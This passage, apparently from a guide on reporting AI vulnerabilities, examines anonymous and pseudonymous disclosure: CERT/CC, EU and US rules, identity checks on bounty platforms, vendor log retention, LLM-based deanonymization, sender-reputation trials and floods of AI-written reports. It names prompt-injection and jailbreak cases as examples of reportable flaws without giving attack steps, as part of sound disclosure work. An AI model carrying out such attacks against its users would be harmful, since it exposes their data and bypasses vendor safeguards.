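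These figures count credits, not people, so one prolific person could account for many of them. They may also include people who were anonymous only to the public, because a vendor can know who "Anonymous" is and agree to leave the name out. The 1,129 credits are few compared with the more than 300,000 entries on the CVE list, although many of those entries credit nobody. Anonymous credit is therefore an accepted practice in software security but probably not the usual one, and the database doesn't show how often people use it for AI flaws.

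### How CERT/CC treats a reporter without a name

CERT/CC lets people report under a pseudonym and still take part in the case. According to its *For Reporters*, the student can open an account on its VINCE system without giving any personal information. CERT/CC suggests using a disposable email address and an invented display name, which is all the vendors in the case will see. CERT/CC calls this taking part "anonymously", but the account is pseudonymous, and the student could use the same pseudonym for the next report.

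If a report isn't tied to an account, its sender can't open the case files, so they can't answer an engineer's question or object when a vendor marks itself unaffected. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* warns companies that the coordinators may also have no way to contact the sender.

A sender who left an email address can decide to take part later by opening an account with the same address, which gives them access to the original report and the discussion. They can't add an address afterward, so someone who is unsure about taking part should create a disposable one before sending the report.

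All these instructions describe VINCE, so a reporter should check that its successor, VINCE-NT, also accepts pseudonyms before relying on it.

### Rights to anonymity in official rules

EU law gives people a right to report vulnerabilities anonymously to a national coordinator, but not to the vendor. Article 12 of the NIS 2 directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires each member state to choose a coordinator and ensure that people can report to it "anonymously where they so request". The coordinator must protect the reporter's anonymity and ensure "diligent follow-up action". The follow-up duty is valuable because an anonymous reporter can't do much to chase an unanswered report.

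The article covers vulnerabilities in digital products and services. A prompt injection that forwards a user's mail should qualify. The nurse's faulty summary probably doesn't, since it happens without an attack. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may or may not qualify.

Countries carry out the rule differently. ENISA's *CVD Policy*, an overview by the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a German government portal with an anonymous reporting channel and a Slovenian information security law that gives people the right to report anonymously. Croatia and Hungary take anonymous reports by email. Hungary's coordinator is part of a national security service, which may discourage some of the people who most want to stay anonymous. The Dutch center accepts a pseudonym for reports about central government systems, keeps the reporter's identity confidential and replies within three days.

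Luxembourg's law protects anonymity, but anonymous reporters there lose their say in whether a vendor gets more time to fix a flaw. Under the May 2026 version of the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* from CIRCL, the country's coordinator, reporters need an account and must say clearly that they want to remain anonymous. Otherwise, CIRCL may give their identity to the vendor where it thinks this is necessary. Vendors normally have 60 days to provide a fix. When one asks for longer, CIRCL consults the reporter only "if not anonymous and willing".

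The main US rule on anonymous reporting, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (September 2020), requires federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and state clearly in them that people may report anonymously. Agencies may ask for contact details but can't require personal information, and they can't limit testing to US citizens or people they have vetted. Under CISA's guidance, agencies should judge anonymous reports on their merits and "never attempt to unmask" someone who reports in good faith.

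A few commenters on the draft directive suggested that CISA clarify how to respond to anonymous reports. CISA answered in *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020), "you don't; they're anonymous". But CISA also tells agencies to answer every good-faith reporter they can reach, using whatever name or pseudonym the person has given.

The directive would cover a chatbot that a federal agency ran on its website, if the agency's supplier allowed outside testing. It doesn't bind the company that trained the model. So neither the EU rule nor the US one gives anyone a right to report anonymously to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Someone in the EU can still report through the national coordinator, which must contact the vendor.

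### What AI vendors ask a reporter to prove

Longpre and colleagues found that only three of 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports in 2025. Since then, the platforms that run Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties have begun to ask for identification.

As of December 3, 2026, HackerOne's *ID Verification* required everyone to pass an identity check before submitting to a bounty program. Researchers photograph a physical passport, identity card, residence permit or driver's license for an outside company, which may also ask for a selfie. They can't use a VPN during the check and must repeat it every year. Unpaid disclosure programs are exempt.

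Bugcrowd announced a similar rule for its managed bounties from May 2026. Under Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, researchers provide a live selfie and a government document, normally only once. Both platforms want to receive fewer poor reports.

| Channel | What the reporter has to provide | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Government ID to HackerOne; a HackerOne username to Anthropic | HackerOne, Dec 2026; Anthropic, May 2026 |
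| Anthropic's direct submission form | Possibly nothing; unclear whether the ID rule applies | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | An email address | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | An application, a HackerOne account and a signed non-disclosure agreement; government ID to HackerOne | Anthropic, May 2026; HackerOne, Dec 2026 |
| OpenAI security and safety bounties | Government ID and a selfie to Bugcrowd, if these count as managed bounties | Bugcrowd, 2026 |
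| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Name, affiliation, experience, an existing ChatGPT account and a signed non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI, Jul 2026 |
| OpenAI's direct email address | An email address | OpenAI, Apr 2025 |

The unpaid disclosure program that Anthropic closed in May 2026 treated contact details as optional, but the bounty that replaced it falls under HackerOne's identity rule. A person who wants a bug fixed and doesn't want money may therefore have to show a passport first, though probably nobody planned this.

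The direct form may be a way around this. It runs on HackerOne's embedded form, which has accepted anonymous reports, but HackerOne's instructions for the form don't mention the newer rule. Anthropic's unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks is probably exempt, since HackerOne applies the rule only to bounties.

Both platforms can still take reports without proof of identity. The US Social Security Administration accepts anonymous reports through Bugcrowd and needs only an email address. An AI vendor could offer the same by opening an unpaid program alongside its bounty program.

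Identity checks also exclude some people who are willing to sign their reports. People can't take part if HackerOne's verification company doesn't support their country's identity document, and HackerOne makes no exceptions. Researchers under 18 have to ask HackerOne's support staff for another way to verify their identity.

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated in July 2026, encourages people who prefer anonymity to use a pseudonym. HackerOne also offers them an email alias, so that vendors can write to them without seeing their real address. A researcher can thus use a pseudonym with Anthropic and the public, while HackerOne knows their legal name from their passport. The name stays private as long as HackerOne keeps its records safe and no court orders it to hand them over.

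### Why payment usually requires a name

Payment required identification long before these submission rules. According to HackerOne's *Tax Forms*, a researcher must provide a valid tax form and pass an identity check before receiving any monetary award, and the names on both must match. HackerOne won't send the money to a third party, so a pseudonymous reporter can't have a friend collect it.

Tax law explains part of this. The IRS, the US tax agency, requires anyone who claims to be a US person to put a taxpayer number on the withholding form. Some foreigners don't need a US number, but they still have to give their name on a form.

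Sanctions law is the other reason. HackerOne is based in the United States and can't pay residents of countries under certain US sanctions. A company that doesn't know who a reporter is can't check where they live or whether they are on a sanctions list. Anthropic's bounty bars such people from taking part, even without payment.

Until recently, a researcher could avoid these checks by giving up the reward. HackerOne now requires ID verification to submit a report, so refusing the money no longer helps. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* first attributed the new rule to payment regulations and had to be corrected, since the checks for payment already existed.

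Some senders can leave an email address and decide later whether they want to be paid. Bugcrowd's *Submitting a Vulnerability Using Embedded Form* explains that they get a claim ticket, which they can use to log in and collect a reward. HackerOne's *External Payments* describes something similar for people who reported a valid flaw without an account. On Intigriti, a European bounty platform, a sender who uses the anonymous form appears as "unknown_researcher" and can't claim or track the report, according to Intigriti's *Embedded submission form*.

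### What the vendor's logs may reveal

A pseudonym gives less protection from the vendor of a hosted model than from the maker of ordinary software. Someone with a copy of a desktop program can often test it offline. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so each test leaves a prompt there, along with the time and the account that sent it.

The details that make a report useful also make its author easier to find. The nurse's report would include the text of her made-up letter, the date, and the fact that she ran the letter 120 times in new conversations. An engineer who searched the logs for that text would probably find one account, which might have her phone number or payment card attached. Sending the report through a lawyer wouldn't change this if she had done the tests herself.

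This is an inference from how hosted services work, and no AI vendor is known to have traced an anonymous reporter this way. But when Anthropic said that some of the outputs Pliny posted didn't come from Fable 5, it didn't explain how it knew. Searching its logs would have been one obvious way to find out.

The risk depends on how long a vendor keeps its logs. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept prompts sent through its API for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Anthropic's consumer terms that year allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them as breaking the usage policy. Participants in the biological jailbreak bounty agree that Anthropic may indefinitely store the data they submit.

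The nurse could delete her tests and wait a month or so before reporting, but patients would keep getting wrong summaries in the meantime. Waiting would help a jailbreaker even less, because the classifiers flag requests for forbidden material.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise reporters confidentiality, but those promises limit only what each company tells others. Neither company has an equivalent of CISA's instruction to federal agencies not to unmask a reporter.

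A reporter who tries to hide their tests by leaving the required HackerOne username out of requests to Anthropic breaks the policy that the safe harbor depends on. Opening a second account with false details may also breach a vendor's usage terms, and it looks bad if the company later has to decide whether the reporter acted in good faith.

Having a go-between repeat the tests is safer. If a university laboratory reproduces the flaw from its own research account and reports its own results, engineers who search for the reported prompts will find the laboratory's account. The student's earlier tests are still in the logs, but the report won't lead engineers to them if the laboratory words its prompts differently. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, the student can run the tests on their own computer, so the developer has no prompts to search.

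### Can a language model recognize the writer?

A report's writing style may also reveal who wrote it. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), well before today's language models, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues used features such as word choice and punctuation to match anonymous blog posts to 100,000 possible authors. Their software identified the right author about 20 percent of the time. That is far too unreliable to accuse anyone, but random guessing would be right only once in 100,000 tries.

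Language models can help identify pseudonymous writers from what they write about as well as how they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had models extract personal clues from pseudonymous accounts, search for likely matches and compare the best candidates. In one test, the system linked users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Across the experiments, it found up to 68 percent of the true matches at a setting where 90 percent of its answers were right, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

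Those accounts contained much more material than a typical vulnerability report. A page about hidden text in an email reveals little about where its author lives or works, so these results probably overstate the danger for a single anonymous message. They apply better to a lasting pseudonym, because each report under the same name adds a few clues, such as a favorite tool or a time zone. A long record makes a pseudonym more valuable, but it also makes the person easier to identify because a model has more to compare with their signed work.

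Having a language model rewrite the report can hide the author's style, but it won't remove identifying facts, such as the name of a product that only one hospital uses. Anthropic may close a report "written by AI" if it is only theoretical, so the reporter would need to include a working demonstration. The student shouldn't ask the vendor's assistant to rewrite the report, because the draft would then be in the same logs as the tests.

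## Does the sender's identity change whether a report is acted on?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI vendors take a report less seriously when the sender hides their name. Such an experiment would be awkward to run. Only a few companies train leading models, so the sample would be small, and a vendor that received the same flaw from two senders would close the second report as a duplicate. Its engineers might also trust strangers even less once they learned of the test.

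The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have warned thousands of website owners and hosting companies about security and privacy problems, varying who signed the warning. Others have compared decisions on bug bounty reports, or asked company directors and auditors how they would treat an anonymous allegation. The website trials have the best designs, but a small business with a hacked website is not much like an AI company such as OpenAI.

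### The same warning from three senders

Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, ran the first randomized trial of sender reputation. They drew a random sample from a private list of websites that Asprox, a network of hijacked computers, had infected. They told nobody about roughly half of the sampled sites. For each of the other 240, they sent one notice to the hosting company and one to the owner, 480 in all.

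Each notice came from one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, an established nonprofit that fights malware. Each linked to cleanup advice on a website that matched its sender, and the notices were otherwise identical. The team then checked every site for 16 days. The attackers changed their methods partway through, so the table shows two rounds separately.

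| Sender | Sites cleaned, December 2014 | Sites cleaned, January–February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% of 17 | 26% of 229 |
| Unknown individual | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of about 20 | 48% of 62 |

Notices helped a great deal whoever sent them, and the differences between senders were not statistically significant. In the larger round, the individual did as well as StopBadware. But the groups were small, and by a rough calculation the second-round figures are compatible with anything from a 17-percentage-point advantage for StopBadware to a 19-point advantage for the individual. A huge effect of reputation is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

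Spam filters may also have hidden an effect of the sender's identity. Cetin and colleagues note that filters sometimes catch mail from the kinds of addresses the university and StopBadware used, while mail from Gmail gets through.

Of the 240 notices to site owners, 173 bounced. Only one notice to a hosting company did, so most readers were hosting company staff who deal with complaints all day. That makes the trial more relevant to AI vendors than it first seems. The recipient also mattered far more than the sender. InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites in the sample, while OVH cleaned 8 of 38.

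Only 89 of the 480 contacts replied, and 78 of those replies were automatic. Yet 48 percent of the sites whose contacts never replied were clean after 16 days, compared with about 27 percent of the sites nobody had been told about. So a reporter who hears nothing from an AI vendor can't conclude that nobody acted.

### Does a personal name help?

A larger trial comes closer to the student's choice of whether to sign. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, checked the million most popular websites for two kinds of security problem and emailed the operators of more than 20,000 affected sites. Some operators got an email from "Ben Stock", the lead author, while others got the same text from "Vulnerability Notification", at the same research institute's address.

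Among sites that had exposed their code repositories, 25.8 percent fixed the problem whichever sender emailed them. Among sites with an outdated version of WordPress, a publishing program, 16.2 percent fixed it after the email with a name and 17.7 percent after the one without. Each group had more than 1,500 sites, so the name probably didn't raise the fix rate by more than about three points. A digital signature, which let recipients verify the sender, didn't help either.

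Both emails carried the institute's address, so these results don't show how operators would treat someone with no institution behind them. The results are more encouraging for a student who asks a university laboratory to report the penguin newsletter, because the laboratory may lose very little by leaving out the student's name.

### The letter from the lawyers

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial on 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without shortening their visitors' IP addresses, which a German court had recently treated as a breach of privacy law. When a university law group sent a letter that mentioned possible fines, 76.3 percent of owners had fixed the problem by the end of the two-month study. When computer scientists sent an email about visitors' privacy, 33.9 percent had, compared with 9.2 percent of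 owners who received no message. The letter and the email differed in medium and content as well as sender, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the sender.

The lawyers' letter differed from the computer scientists' email in its sender, its medium and its argument. Maass and colleagues tested every combination of these, so it is possible to change one at a time:

- The computer scientists' email about privacy led 33.9 percent of owners to fix the problem.
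- When their email mentioned fines instead, 60.7 percent did.
- When they sent the message about fines as a letter, 64.6 percent did.
- When the law group sent that letter, 76.3 percent did.

When the changes are made in this order, the legal argument accounts for 27 of the 42 points between the extremes, the sender for 12 and the letter for 4. A different order shifts these shares, partly because each group had only 150 to 300 owners, but the legal argument makes the largest difference in every order.

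The averages across all groups show the same pattern. By the end of the study, 59.7 percent of owners who heard from the law group had fixed the problem, compared with 56.1 percent for a private citizen and 54 percent for the computer scientists. But the team mistakenly mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group, including those to owners whose first letter had not mentioned them, so the figures from before the reminders give a cleaner comparison.

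| What varied | Version | Fixed before the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Law group | 45% |
| | Private citizen | 40% |
| | Computer scientists | 39% |
| Medium | Letter | 44% |
| | Email | 34% |
| Argument | Breach of EU privacy law, with possible fines | 50% |
| | Breach of EU privacy law | 43% |
| | Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |

Among the senders, only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. Owners who answered a survey rated the private citizen's messages as the least trustworthy, and some wondered why a private person would spend money on a stamp to tell them about their website. Yet the citizen did about as well as the computer scientists, so people's stated trust in a sender is evidently a poor guide to what they do.

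Maass and colleagues suspect that owners considered whether the sender could cause them trouble. A law group could, and perhaps a citizen who cites the law could too, but computer scientists seem less likely to sue. The survey didn't ask about this, so it is a guess, but it fits the larger effect of mentioning fines.

Naming the rule that an AI flaw breaks may therefore help a report more than adding a university's letterhead. The nurse could say that the assistant reversed a medication instruction and quote the vendor's safety policy. She should not hint at what she will do if the vendor ignores her, because vendors' rules forbid threats.

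### Official warnings that looked like spam

Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, compared three senders with some standing. Attackers had altered 581 German websites so that people who clicked on them in search results landed on fake shops and similar sites. The owners received an email from a university, their hosting company, or the German government's computer emergency response team (CERT). Those who neither replied nor fixed the site got a reminder two weeks later.

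After eight weeks, 58 percent of the notified sites were still compromised. Hennig and colleagues could measure how long 467 sites stayed compromised, including some whose owners had received no email. The average was 39.6 days when the hosting company sent the email, 39.8 when the university did, 41.9 when the federal CERT did, and 51.6 when no one did. The differences between senders were not significant. It also made no significant difference whether the email warned of technical consequences, damage to the site's reputation, or neither.

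Hennig and colleagues assigned only the wording at random, though they call this a randomized controlled experiment. The hosting companies wrote to their own customers. The team divided the remaining sites "semi-purposively" between the university, the federal CERT and the group that received nothing, and it always warned schools and doctors. A difference between senders, or the lack of one, could therefore partly reflect which sites each of them wrote to. The experiment also didn't include an unknown individual as a sender, so its results don't show whether the student should sign.

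The interviews are more useful here. Hennig and colleagues spoke with 42 owners who hadn't fixed their sites. Fourteen had overlooked the email or couldn't remember it, and 11 had read it but thought it was spam. One said that someone who sells cakes online wouldn't know what a CERT was. Another couldn't believe that a federal office would examine an unimportant website for free.

A sender's reputation helps only if the recipient recognizes the name and believes the message is real. Security staff at an AI company would recognize CERT/CC immediately and could easily verify a message from it, so reputation might matter more to them than to the website owners in this trial, even though the trial found no difference between senders.

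### What CERT/CC tells its analysts to look for

CERT/CC's guidance for its own analysts, *Report Credibility*, tells them to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to change their minds. CERT/CC would rather waste some time on a bad report than reject a good one. If the vendor or an independent analyst confirms the flaw, CERT/CC's analysts may treat the report as credible. Otherwise, they weigh a list of indicators without calculating a score.

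All six indicators in a report's favor concern its content. The report:

- identifies what is affected
- gives enough detail to reproduce the flaw
- describes how an attack would work
- suggests ways to limit the damage
- includes demonstration code or steps
- neither exaggerates nor understates the impact

Most of the signs that count against a report are failures to do these things. Others include raw output from a testing tool, misused technical terms, a video in place of a written explanation, and an attempt to sell the recipient something. A signed report from a security company could show that last sign if it included a sales pitch.

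CERT/CC's list of indicators that count against a report does not include a missing name, employer or qualification. CERT/CC considered adding poor grammar but decided against it because many reporters write in a second language. Only two of the indicators depend on anything outside the report itself. One is that the reporter is known for low-quality submissions, and the other is that the analyst's colleagues don't find the report credible.

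CERT/CC doesn't list a good record as a point in a reporter's favor, so under its stated criteria a stranger starts level with a famous researcher and ahead of someone who has sent several bad reports. People with a bad record could avoid that disadvantage by choosing a new pseudonym. In practice, an analyst who recognizes a respected name may well read the report more generously, but CERT/CC hasn't published figures that would show whether this happens.

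CERT/CC is suspicious of reports that claim a dire impact from a flaw that was trivial to find, because other people have usually already found the easy flaws in an established product. That suspicion is reasonable for a web browser but less reliable for AI systems, since people have built universal jailbreaks by combining simple, public techniques. A report of an easy jailbreak with serious consequences may therefore be accurate, but an unknown reporter would have more trouble overcoming the suspicion than a well-known one.

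The emphasis on content has some experimental support. Cetin and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Vasek and Moore in which 62 percent of infected websites were clean 16 days after a detailed notice, compared with 45 percent of those sent no notice. Short notices with little detail did no better than sending none.

### Do bug bounties favor known reporters?

Nine bug hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) said that programs don't take reporters seriously if they lack a reputation. This is a problem for beginners, who need to get reports accepted to earn one. But bug hunters who rated the benefits of taking part put reputation second from last.

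Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, looked for favoritism in 9,942 public reports on HackerOne. They used software to find pairs of reports that described nearly the same flaw but had different outcomes. In 155 of the 259 pairs (60 percent), the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome. In 66, that reporter got the worse outcome, and in 38 the reputations were equal.

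This correlation could arise in several ways without favoritism. HackerOne calculates reputation from past decisions, adding seven points for a resolved report and subtracting ten for spam. Zheng and colleagues took the scores from reporters' profiles, which appear to show current reputation rather than reputation when each report arrived. So some reporters may have high scores partly because of the decisions in the study.

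The two reports in a pair could also go to different organizations. In one pair, two people each reported a website that lacked protection against clickjacking, which tricks users into clicking on something they can't see. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem for a reporter with 8,342 points. Kubernetes, a software project, took no action on the report from someone with 44 points, because an attacker couldn't change anything sensitive on that page. The pair is weak evidence of bias because different organizations were judging different websites.

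Zheng and colleagues also trained a language model to predict from a report's text whether reviewers would accept it. Of the reports it predicted would be rejected, reviewers had accepted 59 percent of those from people with high reputations and 31 percent of those from people with low ones. The researchers conclude that reviewers are more lenient toward people they trust. That may be true, but experienced reporters probably send more valid reports, and the model wasn't given their screenshots or videos.

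A small code review experiment, *An Eye for Trust* (2026), did control for content. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues showed 37 students six proposed changes to a program and labeled the author of each as either a senior developer who charged $100 an hour or a developer who charged $40. The label affected where the students looked, but it didn't significantly affect how well they judged the code. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect. Its methods section also describes what seems to be another experiment, with an AI coding assistant, so the result needs some caution.

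### Anonymous allegations at work

None of these studies tested someone who openly refused to give a name. The nearest evidence comes from workplace whistleblowing. In a 2011 paper, James Hunton and Jacob Rose reported that members of corporate audit committees found an anonymous allegation less credible than the same allegation from a named person, and were willing to spend less on investigating the anonymous one.

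The 2011 result deserves little weight without an independent replication, though it would be strong evidence if the data were sound. In 2014, Bentley University, where Hunton had worked, concluded that he had fabricated data for two other papers and warned that the rest of his research there was suspect. Journals later retracted dozens of his articles.

Guthrie, Norman and Rose ran a 2012 experiment without Hunton and found that heads of internal audit also rated an anonymous allegation as less credible. Rose worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check. Participants in both experiments judged a written scenario, while real investigators can collect evidence and change their minds.

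NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, publishes annual figures from real investigations. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations in 2025, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. A report is "substantiated" if the investigation confirms at least part of it. NAVEX's figures have long shown that anonymous reports are substantiated less often than named ones.

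It is tempting to conclude that anonymous reporters are less honest or less careful, but two other explanations could produce the same gap.

Investigators can't always ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, which can make a true report harder to confirm. Suppose half of all reports are true, named or anonymous. If investigators can confirm 90 percent of the true reports when they can question the reporter, and 60 percent when they can't, they will substantiate 45 percent of named reports and 30 percent of anonymous ones. Many hotlines let anonymous reporters return to answer questions, but some reporters never do. NAVEX tracks how often they come back.

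**Anonymous reporters may report different things than named ones.** Substantiation rates vary widely by subject. In 2025, investigators substantiated 83 percent of reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). The global rate for retaliation complaints in 2024 was 18 percent, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*.

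Suppose, in round figures, that investigators substantiate 80 percent of threat reports and 20 percent of the other kind, whether or not the reporter gives a name. If threats make up half of the named reports and a fifth of the anonymous ones, investigators will substantiate 50 percent of named reports and 32 percent of anonymous ones. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the difference in subject. The shares of threat reports are invented, but a fair comparison would have to match named and anonymous reports by subject.

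Some anonymous reports are probably worse than signed ones. In her ethics column *Who's Really to Blame When a White Hat Goes Gray?*, Cherepanova (2026) warns that anonymity makes it easier to pass on gossip or settle scores. She notes that anonymous reports arrive without the context people normally use to judge credibility, but she doesn't consider them generally unreliable.

Knowing who sent a report usually matters more for a workplace allegation than for an AI flaw. If someone alleges that a manager altered invoices, it helps to know whether the accuser worked in accounting and whether the manager had just denied them a promotion. An engineer who receives the penguin newsletter can check the report by sending the newsletter to a test account, whoever reported it.

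### What carries over to AI vendors

The website trials differ from AI reporting in ways that could matter. The people contacted ran or hosted websites and hadn't necessarily invited anyone to look for problems. Many owners never noticed the email or didn't know how to fix the site. An AI vendor with a bounty has asked for reports and pays people to read them, so a stranger's message is less likely to be lost in spam. But those readers, unlike the website owners, can often see a reporter's past record.

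The least reputable senders weren't openly anonymous, either. In Cetin and colleagues' study, the individual's notice contained no personal name, but neither did the notices from the university and StopBadware, and all three gave an address for replies. In Maass and colleagues' study, the private citizen's letters included a home address. None of the senders said they preferred to withhold their identity. A vendor might take such a statement as a sensible precaution against legal action, or as a sign that the sender has broken the rules.

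How much the sender's identity matters probably depends on how easily the vendor can check the claim. A researcher can confirm that a website still redirects visitors by loading a page. An intermittent AI flaw may take many tests to reproduce, and an engineer may keep trying longer for some senders than for others. Suppose an engineer tests the nurse's letter 10 times if the report comes from a stranger, but 60 times if it comes from a hospital the company knows. If the assistant drops the "not" in 5 percent of runs, the engineer has about a 40 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once when testing the stranger's report, and about a 95 percent chance when testing the hospital's. An engineer who judges the results fairly could therefore still reject strangers' reports more often.

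A vendor may be reluctant to spend a specialist's afternoon on an anonymous report when checking it takes scarce expertise, as it does for a biological jailbreak. The reporter can help by making the claim easier to check, for example by attaching a script that runs the test 60 times and counts the failures. A go-between with its own specialists could also check the model's answer before passing the report on.

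Personal connections may matter more than general reputation. Cetin and colleagues stress that they wrote to general addresses and didn't study reports between people who already knew each other. Some hosting companies trust certain reporters enough to act on their notices automatically. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had contacts at AI companies, which the student wouldn't gain just by signing a legal name.

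In the Fable 5 episode, Amazon's report led to a recall, while Anthropic disputed Pliny's pseudonymous claim. This doesn't settle whether the sender's identity mattered, because the two reports also differed in content. Pliny's pseudonym is also too well known for the case to show how an unknown sender would be treated. The administration stressed its source's credibility when it defended the order, but this is evidence about how a government treats reports, rather than how a vendor does.

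A vendor could learn much more, without deceiving anyone, by hiding the reporter's name, record and employer from its triage staff for a random half of incoming reports. It could then compare how many reports it accepted in each group and how quickly it fixed them. If it normally accepts about half, it would need roughly 400 reports in each group for a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in acceptance. One AI company might take a long time to collect that many comparable reports, but a platform such as HackerOne could run the test across many programs.

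## Why do overloaded programs favour reporters with a record?

The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd now use a reporter's record to decide whose reports their staff read first and, in some programs, who may submit. They tightened these rules in 2026, when reports began to arrive much faster than people could check them.

### A flood of reports, not all of it junk

A language model can write a convincing vulnerability report in a minute or two, but an engineer may need hours to confirm that the flaw doesn't exist. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were among the first to complain. By 2025 fewer than 5 percent of the reports to curl's bug bounty described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 percent, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). In May 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced instant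 bans for anyone submitting "AI slop", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help.

Curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, and returned to HackerOne in March without paying rewards. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop had stopped and that curl was receiving more reports than before, and better ones. Curl stopped paying at about the time the models improved, so its experience doesn't show which change stopped the slop.

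HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier, according to Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, stresses that the share of valid reports held steady, at about 25 percent. That still left about 15,000 more invalid reports to reject than in the same month a year before, and about 5,000 more valid ones to fix, while companies were fixing only 19 percent more flaws. Growth then sped up, and third-quarter volume was 130 percent above the previous year's, as Lee (2026) reported for the company in *Navigating the AI Wave*.

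Bugcrowd's queues grew by more than 334 percent over three weeks in March, and most of the new reports were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd traced some of them to beginners running AI agents and some to automated pipelines. Others seemed to come from security firms that sent vague reports through several accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts as free training data for their own AI systems.

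A program can't solve this by rejecting everything a machine helped to write. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that in a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, the share of reports whose authors said they had used AI rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent by spring. According to HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, HackerOne received more than 1,100 reports from autonomous agents in 2025, and nearly half were valid. That rate is above the platform's average. Laszka (2018) also documented that invalid reports were a problem for bounty platforms long before language models could write them.

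### Apple's cap and the delayed macOS flaw

In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days or ask for a higher one, which Apple says is easy, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

The cap soon stopped a company with a genuine finding. Bynario, a seven-person security startup, had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, and Apple had patched at least one of the flaws. In 2026 Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. It hit the cap after five reports, so it couldn't report a way for an attacker to gain full control of a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times asked about the case.

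It is unclear which flaw the cap delayed. TechSpot names CVE-2026-43760, a weakness in macOS screen sharing. Fitzl notes in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that Apple patched that flaw on July 27, and the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* shows that Bynario had reported it before then. But in early August the press described the blocked flaw as one Apple was only starting to review. TechSpot probably named the wrong flaw, though the cap could also have delayed CVE-2026-43760 for a few weeks in June or July. On August 6 Apple released an emergency fix for another screen-sharing flaw, which it credited to Bynario and which attackers were exploiting within days. No published timeline connects that flaw to the cap.

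Bradley Chambers, who has managed Apple devices for organizations since 2009, called the cap "the wrong response at exactly the wrong moment." His criticism is fair for a flat limit, which restricts the most productive finders first. Apple has a better rule for people with a bad record, because it lets good enough proof override that record. Apple may stop processing someone's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send unproven ones, but it makes an exception for a report that captures a "Target Flag," a marker in a protected part of the system that a researcher can read only after defeating the protection.

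### GitHub's two programs

GitHub, which hosts software code, sorts reporters rather than counting their reports. Since July 27, 2026, its public bounty has paid much less than its invitation-only program for researchers it calls VIPs (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

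GitHub's public program had paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). VIPs also get faster answers and direct contact with GitHub's engineers.

Researchers qualify for GitHub's VIP program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. These criteria are easier to understand than those GitHub (2023) used for an earlier version of the program, which included earnings of at least $20,000. But GitHub now pays VIP members three or four times as much as newcomers for the same flaw. A newcomer whose first report is critical receives $10,000 for it, a third of what a member would receive, and then qualifies for the program.

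### The thresholds in late 2026

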